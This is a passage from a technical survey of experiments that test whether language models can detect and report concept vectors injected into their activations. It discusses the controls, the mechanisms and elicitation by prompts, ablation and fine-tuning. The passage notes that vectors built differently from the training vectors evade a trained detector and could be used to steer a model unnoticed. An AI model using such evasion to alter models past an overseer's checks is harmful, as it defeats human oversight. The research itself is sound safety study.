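An injection might make the model agreeable only within the story in the standard prompt, which is a long account of researchers who can put thoughts into the model's mind. This narrower version of the explanation is harder to dismiss, because a question about spiders' legs wouldn't reveal the effect. Lederman and Mahowald therefore wrote control questions that stay close to the original prompt but should get a "no". They asked whether another model had received an injection, whether the researcher had given the model the feeling of having hands, and whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into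 a cow.

At many layers, Qwen said "yes" about the other model as often as about itself, so its detections at those layers are no evidence of introspection. Lederman and Mahowald then focused on layers where "yes" answers about the other model were rare. Even there, in trials with a strong injection at layer 30, Qwen said 29 percent of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and affirmed the story about the cow 16.3 percent of the time. Its detection rate at that layer averaged 53.9 percent across injection strengths. At the selected layers, the real question produced more "yes" answers than any control question, and Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the effect is robust there.

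That seems right, but two things weaken it. Picking layers where the model rarely says "yes" about another model guarantees a gap on that control, so only the other questions test the selected layers independently. A 29 percent rate of false claims is also high for a model with no false positives in its ordinary control trials, and a false-positive rate measured only on undisturbed trials would miss these claims.

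### Comparing two injections

An experimenter can also avoid yes-or-no questions, so that a general push toward "yes" cannot help the model. Hahami and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B two sentences, injected the same concept into both at different strengths, and asked which sentence had the stronger injected thought. They then swapped the strengths and asked again, so that a habit of answering "1" would not help either.

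The model was right 83 percent of the time with strengths of 3 and 7 at layer 3, compared with 50 percent for guessing. With strengths of 2 and 6, it was right 73 percent of the time. Pairs of strengths closer together were harder. Accuracy fell to chance when the injections were in later layers, averaging 47 percent from layer 15 onward.

So the same model that showed no detection beyond a yes-bias can use information about the size of an injection. A yes-or-no test would have missed this ability, which is a reason for caution about null results as well as positive ones. To produce this result, later layers only need to compare how strongly two stretches of the residual stream have changed and connect the answer to the right number, so the model need not recognise the disturbance as a thought, or as its own.

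### Noticing that something is odd, but not what

Lindsey's success criterion requires the model to name the concept, but a correct name doesn't by itself show that the model had access to what was in its activations. Once the model has output "yes" for whatever reason, steering alone can supply the name. The model could therefore detect an anomaly without any access to its content, which Lederman and Mahowald call content-agnostic detection.

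If a model had partial access to the content of an injected concept, its wrong guesses should be near misses, such as "cake" for "bread". Qwen named a specific wrong concept 4,733 times, and 3,542 of those guesses, or 74.8 percent, were "apple". "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3 percent, and "dog" was among the most common for both models. The wrong guesses were unrelated in meaning to the injected concepts. They tended to be more concrete and more pleasant than those concepts, even after the researchers removed every "apple" from Qwen's list.

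Qwen's preference for apples is partly explained by the 97 percent probability it gives "apple" when asked to "Name a word". This doesn't fully explain the habit, because the probability is only 2.4 percent for "Pick a random word", and Llama almost never answers "apple" when asked to name a word. Still, the guess seems to come from a stock of default words, which is what matters for the argument.

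Two further experiments tried to separate detection from naming. In the first, Lederman and Mahowald replaced the model's "Ok." at the start of the conversation with the concept word, such as "Bread." A model that based its report on the visible text should claim an injection even when there was none, but neither model ever did. On injection trials, this hint improved naming more than detection. Qwen's largest gains were 17.7 percentage points in naming and 11.4 in detection. Llama's were 9.3 and 7.8, a much less convincing separation.

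In the second experiment, the injection stopped at the end of the prompt, so it no longer acted while Qwen wrote its reply. Correct naming dropped sharply, while detection held up. This is better evidence because it directly removes the suspected source of the name. The timing also fits, since wrong guesses appeared earlier in replies than correct ones, as though the steering took time to override the default word.

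Some evidence, however, suggests that models can detect more than the presence of a change. *Latent Introspection* removed the injection before asking the question and still recovered up to 1.05 bits of information about which of nine concepts the researchers had injected, out of the roughly 3.2 bits needed for perfect identification. A signal that only meant "something is odd" would carry no information about which concept it was. Lederman and Mahowald reply that the method does not clearly show whether the model recognizes the concept or steering just makes the concept's name more likely.

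The term "content-agnostic" can also overstate the results. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, detection depended heavily on the concept, and the vectors predicted much of the variation. So the detection mechanism responds to some property of the vector, but the concept the model names doesn't reflect that property.

Lederman and Mahowald don't think their findings count against introspection. They compare the findings with an influential 1977 account of human self-knowledge by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. On Lederman and Mahowald's reading, the account holds that people detect that something unusual has happened in their own processing, then make up an explanation of what it was.

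### Two conditions for introspection

Singh and colleagues accept that some models detect injections, but they raise a more basic objection about what that detection consists of. Their argument rests on two conditions, privileged access and second-order computation, which rule out different things.

A model that correctly says it finds a long proof difficult does not show privileged access, since it may only have noticed that long proofs are difficult. Song, Lederman and colleagues set a stricter standard in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*. The model's way of learning about its state must be more reliable than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. They asked models about their temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the software picks tokens. A model can seem to know this setting when it has only noticed how random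 the text looks, which any reader could do.

Under this standard, whether a model has privileged access in a concept injection test depends partly on what the third party may examine. An observer who sees only the text can't detect an injection before the model's output changes, so the model has an advantage over that observer. An observer with white-box access, such as a developer, can train a linear probe, and Ferrara's probes detected alterations far better than the models reported them.

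Singh and colleagues don't consider the first condition sufficient, because every computation in a language model uses the model's activations. A model that classifies a film review as positive or negative gets its answer from its own internal states, and nobody calls that introspection. Second-order computation requires a representation about another representation, such as "my normal processing has changed" or "I guessed that answer".

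They give an example of a process that would report injections reliably without anything of the kind. Suppose a programmer adds a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the length of the activation vector exceeds a threshold $\tau$:

$$\lVert h \rVert > \tau$$

In the bread example from the beginning, the untouched vector (1, 1, 3) has a length of about 3.3, and the steered vector (1, 9, 3) has a length of about 9.5. A rule that flags any vector longer than 5 therefore detects the injection. Its output is accurate, depends causally on the internal state and doesn't come from reading any text, but the rule doesn't monitor anything in the sense that interests Singh and colleagues. A network could contain a similar shortcut, in which large activations directly make a particular sentence more likely.

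Accuracy scores can't distinguish this shortcut from real monitoring, because both give the same answers. Singh and colleagues target a strong notion of introspection, a dedicated capacity to inspect one's own states. They don't claim that all the researchers they criticise were defending it.

### Labels that the text gives away

Their first re-analysis concerns a different kind of test, published by Ji-An and colleagues in 2025, in which the model must learn to predict a measurement of its own activations. The model reads short descriptions of actions, some ethical and some not, such as telling a crying baby that you love her or that you hate her. The experimenter measures how far the model's activations point in a chosen direction for each description and labels it "high" or "low". The model then sees a list of labelled examples and predicts the labels of new ones. Because the labels come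 from the model's own activations, accurate predictions look like evidence of self-knowledge.

But the labels may also follow from the meaning of the sentences. One way to choose the direction was to train a classifier to separate ethical from unethical actions. A model could then do well by working out that "high" means "unethical", without consulting its activations. Singh and colleagues ruled this out by shuffling the ethical labels before training the classifier. This made the direction arbitrary, but labels based on it still correctly measured the model's activations. Accuracy in Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B fell almost to the level of always guessing the more common label.

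The other method chose the direction along which the activations vary most. In this case, a simple classifier predicted the labels at least as well as the model did, using the model's representation of the input before any layer had processed it.

Singh and colleagues found the same problem in a 2026 experiment by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, which tests whether a model can report the strength of two competing beliefs. For example, the prompt says that the capital of France is Rome, but the model learned in training that it is Paris. The experimenters measure how strongly each answer shows up across the model's layers, sort the results into three groups, and ask the model to predict the group. Singh and colleagues gave a classifier only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", with no sign that the prompt contained a conflict. On one version of the task, the classifier was right 57 percent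 of the time, compared with 48 percent for Gemma3-27B. In the same test with Llama 3-70B, the classifier scored 50 percent and the model 46 percent. The classifier may have done this well because common names behave differently from rare ones.

The comparison in this last experiment is not quite even, because the classifier trained on 450 examples and the models saw only 30. Still, the answer was available without introspection, so success doesn't prove privileged access. The experiment doesn't show that the models found the answer without introspection, and Singh and colleagues acknowledge that a better version of the test might still meet the condition.

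### Prompts that a model mistakes for injections

Concept injection meets the first condition because the text is the same with and without the injection. The second re-analysis therefore challenges whether it meets the second condition. In Lindsey's experiment, "someone altered my activations" and "my current state is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials, so we can't tell from the score which of them the model's reports track.

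To test whether a model's reports track interventions on its activations or any unusual internal state, Singh and colleagues added a "gaslight" condition that makes the model's state unusual through text alone. Before the usual explanation of the experiment, they tell the model at length that it is obsessed with some concept and must relate everything to it. They do not alter its activations directly, so if its reports track such interventions, it should not report one.

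When given only two possible answers, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern of few false positives and a fair number of detections, but they also labelled many gaslight trials as injections. The result was clearest in Gemma3-27B, which reported an injection on none of the untouched trials, 10.9 percent of real injections (with wide variation between concepts) and 48.5 percent of gaslight trials.

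Singh and colleagues then offered a third answer, so that the model could say someone had manipulated the prompt. None of the models that had passed the two-way test reliably separated the two kinds of manipulation. With the original wording Llama-3.1-70B leaned toward "injection", and Qwen3-32B leaned toward "nothing happened". With a more conversational wording, Llama-3.1-70B answered as follows:

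| What the researchers did | Model says nothing happened | Model says injection | Model says prompt manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injected a concept | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Manipulated the prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

Singh and colleagues count this as a failure because, on injection trials, the model splits its answers almost evenly between the two kinds of manipulation. But the results also differ from what pure anomaly detection would produce. The model answers "injection" more than twice as often after an injection as after a manipulated prompt. Among trials where it reports some manipulation, it chooses "injection" 52 percent of the time after an injection and 38 percent after a manipulated prompt. That is a weak ability to tell the two apart, and it may be weaker than it seems because results vary widely between concepts.

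In the bottom row, the model can read the evidence of manipulation in the prompt itself, yet on 55 percent of those trials its answer is that nothing happened. A model that misses many lines of text about its supposed obsession is having trouble with the task itself, so its errors are poor evidence about introspection in particular. The injection layer may matter too. In the main experiment, Llama-3.1-70B detected injections best at layer 2 of 80. The residual stream there still mostly reflects the words of the prompt, so an injection may resemble a change in the text more than Lindsey's did, two-thirds of the way through Claude.

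Singh and colleagues conclude only that success on the two-way test is no evidence of introspection, not that the models lack it. A system that really monitors its internal states might identify what it was thinking about but not how the thought got there. A model could also pass the three-way test by learning the signature of each manipulation, without any second-order representation.

False alarms matter more than the philosophical distinction to an overseer who wants a tamper alarm. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 conversations, 10 involve tampering with the activations and 100 contain obsessive prompts like the ones in the experiment. At Gemma's rates, the model would raise an alarm for about one of the real injections and about 48 of the obsessive prompts, so only about one alarm in 45 would be correct. Real prompts are rarely this strange, but they vary far more than the control trials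 of an injection experiment.

### Asking where instead of whether

Localization tests avoid some of these problems by asking the model where an injection happened. Every trial contains one injection and only its position varies, so neither a push toward "yes" nor a general sense that something is wrong helps the model answer correctly.

Hahami and colleagues showed Llama-3.1-8B ten numbered sentences, injected a concept into one of them and asked the model which sentence it was. They repeated the test with the same text, injecting the concept at each of the ten positions, so that neither the content of a sentence nor a bias toward certain numbers could raise the score. Accuracy was highest, at 88 percent, for injections at layer 2 and fell to chance (10 percent) for injections beyond layer 8.

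A commenter on Shiller's earlier essay, *Skepticism about introspection in LLMs*, had proposed a version of the test with five sentences to answer the essay's doubts. Accuracy in this version rose with model size. The commenter argued that a model's success "must imply genuine access to its internal states".

Noticing a change does imply access of some kind, since nothing in the text reveals the answer. But an overseer also needs to know when nothing has been injected, and a model forced to choose a sentence can't report that. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (Jiahong Zou and colleagues, September 2026) adds "none" as a possible answer. The model sees ten labelled words, and the researchers either inject a concept at one of them or do nothing. The model must then give the label of the affected word or say "none". Zou and colleagues score only the first token of the answer,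 so the model can't pick up clues from its own writing, and no second model has to grade the reply.

| Model | Names the right position after an injection | Says "none" when nothing happened |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54.5% | 89.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.3% | 62.8% |
| Gemma3-12B | 66.0% | 87.8% |

These figures are averages over six ways of labelling the words, and results were much worse in some formats. When the labels were digits in random order, Llama's answer was "none" on only 4 of 30 runs without an injection. It still located 35.7 percent of injections in that format, so its answers gave some information about where an injection was, but they were almost useless for telling whether there had been one. The averages also come from favourable conditions, because Zou and colleagues tuned the layer and strength for each model and kept the 300 concepts that it located best, though they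 tested on words they had not used for tuning.

Two controls bear on the anomaly explanation. With random vectors of the same size, localization was below chance, so a large disturbance is not enough by itself. Writing the concept word into the list, with no injection, did not make the model reliably report that position. This second result seems to be only a partial answer to the gaslight experiment. A change in the text failed to trigger the report, but one more unrelated word in a list of ten isn't very odd. A tougher version would put a strange phrase at one position and an injection at another, then see which one the model reports.

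### How the model finds the injection

Zou and colleagues also looked for the parts of the network that produce these answers. They used activation patching, which replaces a component's output in one run with its output from another run of the same prompt. If the answer changes, the component contributes to it.

The researchers found two groups of attention heads. Thirty-two "gate heads" in the middle layers, between 2.8 and 4.2 percent of all the heads in each model, affect whether the model reports any position. Copying their outputs from an injected run into an untouched one produced more false reports, and copying in the other direction made "none" a more common answer. One or two "router heads" in a later layer help select the position. After an injection, they attend more to the token immediately after the affected one. When the researchers redirected this attention to a different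 candidate, that candidate became the most common answer in all three models, though the effect was weaker in Gemma.

The gate heads and router heads depend on each other. When the gate heads carried signals from an injection at one position and the router heads carried signals from an injection at a second, the model usually reported the second position. But when the gate heads were in their undisturbed state, the model tended to answer "none" even if the router heads carried the location. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* had described a similar two-stage arrangement in a larger Gemma model.

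This rules out some of the simpler explanations. An identifiable path leads from the injected change to the answer, and the decision to report a change is partly separate from the information about where the change is. This makes it less surprising that the model can detect a change without identifying it, as in the apple guesses.

Whether the path amounts to second-order computation is a separate question. Zou and colleagues note that router heads resemble the heads that retrieve a fact from a long document, except that router heads find their target in the activations. Singh and colleagues would probably take this resemblance as support for their argument that there is no reason to call the circuit behind a self-report introspective if it does not differ significantly from circuits that do ordinary work.

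### Shiller's survey of open models

Most of these experiments test a handful of models each, and they differ in their prompts, layers and ways of counting success. Shiller reran the existing set-ups on many models for Eleos AI, an organisation that studies the welfare of AI systems, and concluded on 4 December 2026 that other complicating factors "generally undermine the case for LLM introspection".

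One factor in the survey is that chatbots deny having mental states as part of their identity as AI systems. A model that answers "I don't have thoughts that anyone could inject" has declined the question, so its "no" is weak evidence about whether it registered a change. An injection could also weaken this habit of denial, and the model would then say "yes" more often even when it had detected nothing. Qwen's claims about having hands could be an example. In Claude, though, injections did not increase "yes" answers to Lindsey's control questions about the model itself, which should trigger the same denials.

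Shiller's conclusion depends on a starting assumption that the way developers train language models isn't likely to produce introspection. *Skepticism about introspection in LLMs* gives the reasons. In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text that people wrote, and inspecting its own activations doesn't obviously help with that. Later stages reward answers that users like or solutions that are correct, and again it is hard to say what a model would gain from introspection that it couldn't get by rereading its own text.

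According to the essay, detecting odd combinations of concepts could be useful because they may need extra processing. It argues that such detection is still several steps short of representing one's own state, and questions why the signal should be about the model at all. Others wrote most of what a model reads, so an oddity might equally be treated as a fact about the writer.

Someone who finds introspection more likely to begin with could accept all of Shiller's results and reach a milder conclusion. According to the survey itself, definitive conclusions are out of reach. Even so, Shiller is right to put the burden of proof on companies that claim more for their own models, and those companies should publish their controls.

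### The case for calling it introspection

Defenders can accept most of these findings and deny that anomaly detection is a rival explanation. Lindsey suggested it as a possible mechanism, in which some component responds when activations differ from what is typical for the context. Zou and colleagues argue that detecting an internal change is introspective access, provided that the report depends on the change, does not come from reading the output, and is not just the change translated directly into an answer. In their task, the text never varies, and an injected concept such as "bread" has no obvious connection to the label "6". To answer correctly, the model must turn a fact about its activations into a quite different kind of statement.

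The comparison with people supports the argument that noticing a change can count as introspection. If human introspection also consists of noticing something unusual and then guessing why, as Lederman and Mahowald suggest, humans would also fail a test that demands more. Singh and colleagues' rule about the length of a vector can also be used to support this argument, because any introspective mechanism will look like a mere detector once it is described in enough detail.

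There is also evidence from the leading models, which critics could not test. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the research behind Anthropic's account of a global workspace in Claude, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) found that the model can also reason flexibly with the representations it can report. This involves more than a direct link from a disturbance to the word "yes". It also partly provides the evidence Singh and colleagues say they would find persuasive, that later processing uses the signal as information about the model's own processing, for instance to hedge an answer. But a representation of bread that the model can report and reason with is still a representation of bread, and the dispute is about whether the model also represents the fact that it is thinking of bread.

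The defenders' argument is a good reply to anyone who says that nothing internal lies behind the reports, because in the better-controlled experiments something clearly does. It is a weaker reason to trust the reports in a safety evaluation, because redefining anomaly detection as introspection does not reduce the false alarms. Even if Gemma's response to a strange prompt counts as introspection, it still misidentifies its cause about half the time.

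Singh and colleagues suggest ways to get better evidence, which would help both sides. One is to vary the suspected cue and the actual intervention separately. If the suspected cue is the length of the model's activation vector, an experimenter can lengthen the vector without injecting a concept, or inject a concept while keeping the length fixed, and see which change the model reports. Another is to check that a signal for abnormal processing responds to several kinds of abnormality, not only the one in the experiment.

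### Which control answers which explanation

| Explanation of a correct answer | Control that tests it | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| The injection makes "yes" likelier for any question | Unrelated questions whose answer is "no", under the same injection | Explains the whole effect in Llama-3.1-8B, but not in Claude or the largest open models |
| The injection makes "yes" likelier within the story the prompt tells | Questions about another model or an impossible experience, in a similar prompt | Matches the detection rate at many layers of Qwen3-235B, but not at all of them |
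| Steering supplies the name of the concept | Stopping the injection before the reply, and checking whether wrong guesses are near misses | Naming falls sharply in Qwen3-235B, and most of its wrong guesses are "apple" |
| The input gives the answer away | A classifier that sees only the input | Matches or beats the models on both prediction tasks that Singh and colleagues re-analysed |
| Any disturbance of the same size would do | Random vectors of matched size | Localization falls below chance in all three models that Zou and colleagues tested |
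| The model reacts to anything strange, including text | A prompt that pushes the same concept, with its own answer option | Open models separate the two poorly or not at all |
| A simple detector triggers the report without representing the model's state | Cases where the detector's cue and the intervention come apart, plus evidence from inside the network | Researchers have found heads that control the report, but disagree about whether they amount to introspection |

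## How prompts and training change the score

Those controls guard against reading too much into a "yes", but a "no" can also mislead. The trained habit of denial or the wording of the question may keep a model from reporting a change that it registered. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities face the same problem and use elicitation, which is prompting or training that brings out an ability the model doesn't show by default. On introspection tests, elicitation can raise the detection rate from almost nothing to over 90 percent, but it can also change what the test measures.

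### A detection that the answer hides

In *Latent Introspection*, Theia Pearson-Vogel and colleagues studied the open-weight model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. When a language model reads a conversation, each layer stores some of its results for every token, and the model uses them to process later tokens. The researchers added a concept vector at layers 21 to 42 (of 64) while the model processed the first user message and a fixed, nearly empty reply. They then removed the vector and asked, "Do you detect an injected thought in your previous message?" The transcript is identical with and without the injection, so any difference in the answer has to come from the stored results.

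The researchers wrote the opening of the answer ("The answer is") and measured the probability that the next token would be "yes". It was 0.2 percent without an injection and 0.3 percent with one. An evaluator who sampled a few hundred replies would have seen almost nothing but denials in both cases. In a blog post about the paper, vgel, Vaněk and colleagues argue that even a tiny shift matters, because some part of the network must be responding to the injection even if other parts outweigh it. This is a reasonable claim about the network, but a shift of a tenth of a percentage point does not help an overseer who reads the answers.

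Next, the researchers added a document to the prompt. It says that the model can introspect, contrary to what it may have heard, explains how later tokens can draw on earlier internal states, and includes the abstract of Lindsey's paper. With the document, the probability of "yes" after an injection rose to 39.9 percent, while the false-positive rate rose by only 0.6 percentage points, to 0.8 percent.

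A general push toward "yes" doesn't explain this, because the same injections moved the answers to plain factual questions by less than 0.2 points. Random vectors of matched size raised "yes" on the injection question by 0.24 points on average across prompts, compared with 21.1 for concept vectors. But in a third control, answers to questions that the model often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, moved by up to 25.8 points, and under several prompts they moved more than answers to the injection question did. An injection can apparently change an answer the model is unsure of, whatever the question is about.

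The logit lens shows roughly how likely "yes" is at each layer. The injection ends at layer 42, but "yes" only becomes more likely from about layer 48. Its probability approaches 100 percent around layers 58 to 62, then drops sharply in the last two or three layers. The paper suggests three explanations for the drop but doesn't test them. The model may have learned in post-training to deny unusual abilities, or it may have read little text in which an AI introspects. The question may also be so unfamiliar that the model defaults to "no".

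### Measuring which concept got through

If the model registers more than a vague disturbance, its internal states should also carry information about which concept the researchers injected. To check, they gave it a numbered list of nine concepts, including "bread", "death" and "truth", and asked for a number. They shuffled the list between runs, so a lingering tendency to say "bread" would not produce the right digit. They then calculated the mutual information between the injected concept $i$ and the chosen concept $j$:

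$$I = \sum_{i,j} P(i,j)\,\log_2 \frac{P(i,j)}{P(i)\,P(j)}$$

Here $P(i,j)$ is the probability that concept $i$ is injected and the model chooses $j$, and $P(i)$ and $P(j)$ are the overall probabilities of injecting $i$ and choosing $j$. If the choice is independent of the injection, $P(i,j)$ equals $P(i)P(j)$, so every logarithm is zero and the total is too. A model that perfectly identified nine equally common concepts would score $\log_2 9$, or about 3.17 bits. A model that could tell only whether the concept was in a group of four or among the other five would score about 0.99 bits.

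With an accurate description of the experiment, the score was 0.61 bits without the document and 1.05 bits with it, slightly better than that two-way split. The best prompt reached 1.66 bits, but the model's yes-or-no detection was at chance under that prompt.

Accuracy alone would have been misleading. With the document, the model chose "programming" on 99.7 percent of the trials where it was injected, but also on 43 percent of trials overall. It identified "love" only 38.9 percent of the time, yet that was eight times its average rate of choosing "love". "Bread" produced no signal. Mutual information corrects for a favourite answer like "programming", but consistent mistakes also raise it. A model that answered "truth" whenever the injected concept was "love", and at no other time, would receive full credit for that concept even though those answers were wrong. The figures also come from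 layer 62, so they measure what someone with white-box access could recover from the model just before it answers.

### When a false explanation works too

The researchers tried 24 prompts, combining four descriptions of the experiment with six choices of background document, one of which was no document. They scored each prompt by balanced accuracy, the average of the rate of "yes" on injection trials and the rate of "no" on the others:

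$$\text{accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[P(\text{yes} \mid \text{injection}) + P(\text{no} \mid \text{no injection})\right]$$

For the prompt with the accurate description and the introspection document, the score is about 70 percent, the average of 39.9 and 99.2 percent. Guessing would score 50 percent.

One prompt falsely stated that a researcher had fine-tuned the model's weights toward some concept, and asked whether the model detected the fine-tuning. With the introspection document, this prompt scored 84 percent, higher than the truthful prompt. Another prompt was deliberately vague and asked only whether some concept seemed "particularly salient". It scored 68 percent with no document and 84 percent with a document of meaningless filler text in mock Latin.

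If a false account of the mechanism helps at least as much as a true one, the introspection document probably makes the model more willing to say "yes", or changes which internal signals affect the answer, rather than teaching the model where to look. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest that mentioning changes to a model's internals triggers denials learned in training, which a persuasive document can overcome and vague wording avoids. They also suggest that the network may already compute something closer to "what seems prominent right now" than to "what was done to my activations".

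The wording also affects what a "yes" means. Under the false description, a "yes" after an injection counts as correct even though the model is agreeing to an untrue statement, since nobody had fine-tuned it. Under the vague question, the model could truthfully answer "yes" without representing that anything had happened to it, because injecting the concept of bread may well make bread salient. The two 84 percent scores are therefore good evidence that information about the injection survives and can reach the answer, but weak evidence that the model can tell that someone altered its activations.

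A prompt that helps one model can lower another's score. Llama-3.3-70B scored 75.2 percent with the accurate description alone. Adding the introspection document cut that to 37.9 percent, because the model then claimed an injection on 97 percent of the trials that had no injection. Qwen2.5-72B did well with the document, but most of the other documents helped it about as much. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* likewise describes the test as highly sensitive to the prompt in open models.

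Ranking models on a single prompt is risky. *Research Notes*, a series of independent replications on open models, describes a 32-billion-parameter model whose net detection was 20 percent. A different prompt raised it to 39 percent, almost level with the 41 percent of a 14-billion-parameter model that had seemed clearly better. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found the ability somewhat steadier across seven prompts in Gemma3-27B and Qwen3-235B. Hints about what an injection might feel like led to more false positives and fewer detections in both models.

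The *Latent Introspection* figures are limited as evidence about safety for two further reasons. The researchers chose the nine concepts partly because the model detected them well, so the rates may not hold for other concepts. In a preliminary experiment, they also injected a vector representing the difference between the model and a version made broadly misaligned by fine-tuning. This made the model more likely to answer "yes", by 2 points on average for the injection question and by 16.6 points for ambiguous questions, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza. The researchers do not count this as detection, although misalignment is much closer than "bread" to what an overseer would want a model to report.

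### Features that hold back a "yes"

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Uzay Macar, Li Yang and colleagues searched Gemma3-27B for the source of the default "no". They used transcoders, interpretability tools that break a layer's computation into features, each of which tends to respond to a recognisable kind of text. They calculated how strongly each feature pushed the answer toward "no" and selected the top 200, which they call gate features. Many of these respond to text in or just before a negative answer. The strongest is most active without an injection and becomes less active as the injection gets stronger.

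When the researchers reset the gates on injection trials to their no-injection values, detection fell from 39.5 to 10.1 percent. When they copied gate values from injection trials into runs without an injection, the model falsely reported one up to 25.1 percent of the time. The gates therefore account for much, but not all, of the decision. The 200 features that most strongly promoted "yes" had almost no effect in the same tests, which is further evidence that the model's reports don't come from a simple tendency to agree.

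Hundreds of thousands of features earlier in the network, which the researchers call evidence carriers, reduce the gates' activity. Some respond to particular content, such as geological terms when the vector stands for "granite", and others respond to generic aspects of text, such as interjections. No small group has much effect by itself, but resetting all of them roughly doubled the activity of the main gate.

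An injection activates the evidence carriers, the carriers suppress the gates, and the model stops defaulting to "no". For concepts that Gemma rarely reported, the main gate was less suppressed, which suggests that the evidence was there but too weak to overcome the default.

Ordinary post-training seems to build this mechanism. OLMo-3.1-32B is an open model with a published version from each stage of its training. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate good answers, OLMo often reported injections that had not happened. The next stage, direct preference optimization, trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. After this stage, false positives fell to about zero while some true detections remained. When Macar and colleagues repeated it with shuffled pairs, which made the "better" and "worse" labels meaningless, the model could no longer distinguish injections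 from controls. The pairs covered everyday subjects such as maths and code, and no single subject was necessary for the effect. A developer could therefore change a model's introspection score unintentionally.

### Removing refusals and adding a vector

Macar and colleagues suspected that training a model to refuse harmful requests also teaches it to deny having thoughts. Earlier research had linked refusals to a single direction $r$ in a model's activations, which researchers find by comparing its activations on harmful and harmless requests. To remove it, they subtract the part of the residual stream $h$ that points along $r$, with a weight $w$ that sets how much to remove:

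$$h' = h - w\,\frac{h \cdot r}{\lVert r \rVert^2}\,r$$

Removing this direction throughout Gemma raised its detection rate from 10.8 to 63.8 percent, and the rate at which it both detected and named the concept from 4.6 to 24.1 percent. False positives rose from 0 to 7.3 percent. Four other open models also improved, by varying amounts. Removing a random direction of the same size generally did not help.

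The size of the jump depends partly on the injection strength. The researchers used strength 2 because the altered model became incoherent at higher strengths. Unaltered Gemma detects about 38 percent of injections at strength 4, and the gain over that figure is about 26 points instead of 53.

The altered Gemma also produces more false positives. In a hypothetical 1,000 conversations, ten of which involve an injection, it would raise about six correct alarms and 72 false ones. No developer would release this model, since it has lost much of its ability to refuse harmful requests. Its score helps estimate what the ordinary model may detect but not report, but it can't replace the ordinary model's score.

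Unaltered Gemma had a false-positive rate of zero, but the researchers measured it only on trials that the prompt numbered 1 to 10. The heading "Trial 30" reliably made Gemma claim that it had detected apples.

The researchers' other method does not target refusals. They trained a single vector, called a bias vector, and added it at one layer on every run, with or without an injection. The training used 400 concepts, with equal numbers of injected and untouched runs. On 100 concepts not used in training, the vector raised detection by 74.7 percentage points and detection with correct naming by 54.7 points, with no false positives. The pattern of which injection layers worked best stayed broadly the same, so the researchers conclude that the vector mainly amplifies an existing mechanism. The method's simplicity supports this conclusion, because one fixed vector leaves little room for a new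 mechanism.

Their follow-up tests found that the vector has a component that promotes "yes". With the vector in place, the main gate mattered less to the answer and later layers mattered more. Gemma also got worse at other kinds of self-knowledge. It recognised 16.1 percent of replies that someone else had written in its name, down from 36.3 percent. When a hint in a general-knowledge question changed its answer, it mentioned the hint in its reasoning 21.5 percent of the time, down from 37.5 percent. The researchers suspect that the short, confident answers in the training data caused these declines. An evaluator who saw only the injection score would have concluded that the model had become better at reporting on itself.

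### Training a model to pass

In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven open-weight models directly for the test, fine-tuning them on 500 concepts to report injections and name the concept. Half of the detection examples contained a concept vector for the model to name. The rest included runs with no injection, random vectors, and prompts that suggested the wrong concept.

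After training, the best model, Qwen2.5-32B, detected 95.5 percent of injections of 121 new concepts, up from 7.9 percent, and named 71.2 percent of them correctly. The weakest, Llama 3 8B, reached 43.3 percent. No model gave a false positive on the 125 clean control trials, which puts the true false-positive rate below about 2.4 percent with 95 percent confidence. But Gemma 2 9B had false-positive rates of 4 to 6 percent when the researchers varied the position of the injection.

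The training had serious side effects. Gemma's score on school maths problems fell from 82.8 to 13 percent, and the trained Qwen model complied with 23 percent of harmful requests even without steering, up from 1 percent. Detecting an injection also didn't help the models resist it. All five models the researchers checked became easier to steer toward a wrong answer.

It is hard to tell whether training like this reveals an existing ability or creates a new one. Singh and colleagues left fine-tuned models out of their experiments because fine-tuning may give a model a mechanism for that specific task. Testing on new concepts can't answer the question if the researchers build all the vectors in the same way, so Fonseca Rivera and Africa built vectors by other methods, scaled them to the same size and retested the detector. Similarity here is the cosine of the angle between a vector and the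 kind used in training, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated.

| How the researchers built the vector | Similarity to training vectors | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages, as in training | 1.00 | 89% |
| Difference of geometric medians | 0.94 | 96% |
| Boundary found by a support vector machine | 0.80 | 89% |
| Ridge regression | 0.70 | 64% |
| Principal component analysis | 0.29 | 1% |
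| Independent component analysis | 0.29 | 3% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.24 | 9% |
| Random direction | 0.00 | 0% |

Detection falls almost to zero when the vectors don't resemble those in the training data. Fonseca Rivera and Africa conclude that the model learned to detect particular directions, not anomalies in general. Their training data encouraged this by treating "no injection" as the correct answer on runs with a random vector. The model therefore learned to deny a real change to its activations whenever the change had no recognisable meaning. That is reasonable if the goal is to detect concepts, but a flaw if the goal is to detect tampering. Someone who wanted to steer the model unnoticed could use a method from the lower half of the table, provided the resulting vector still had the effect they wanted.

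Measurements inside the trained Gemma suggest that training did something between revealing an ability and installing one. As the vectors for different concepts pass through the later layers, they gradually rotate toward one shared direction, which the model turns into a report of an injection. The untrained model transforms the vectors in a similarly regular way, but toward a direction that doesn't trigger a report. So training seems to have redirected an existing process and connected it to an answer, at least for familiar kinds of vectors.

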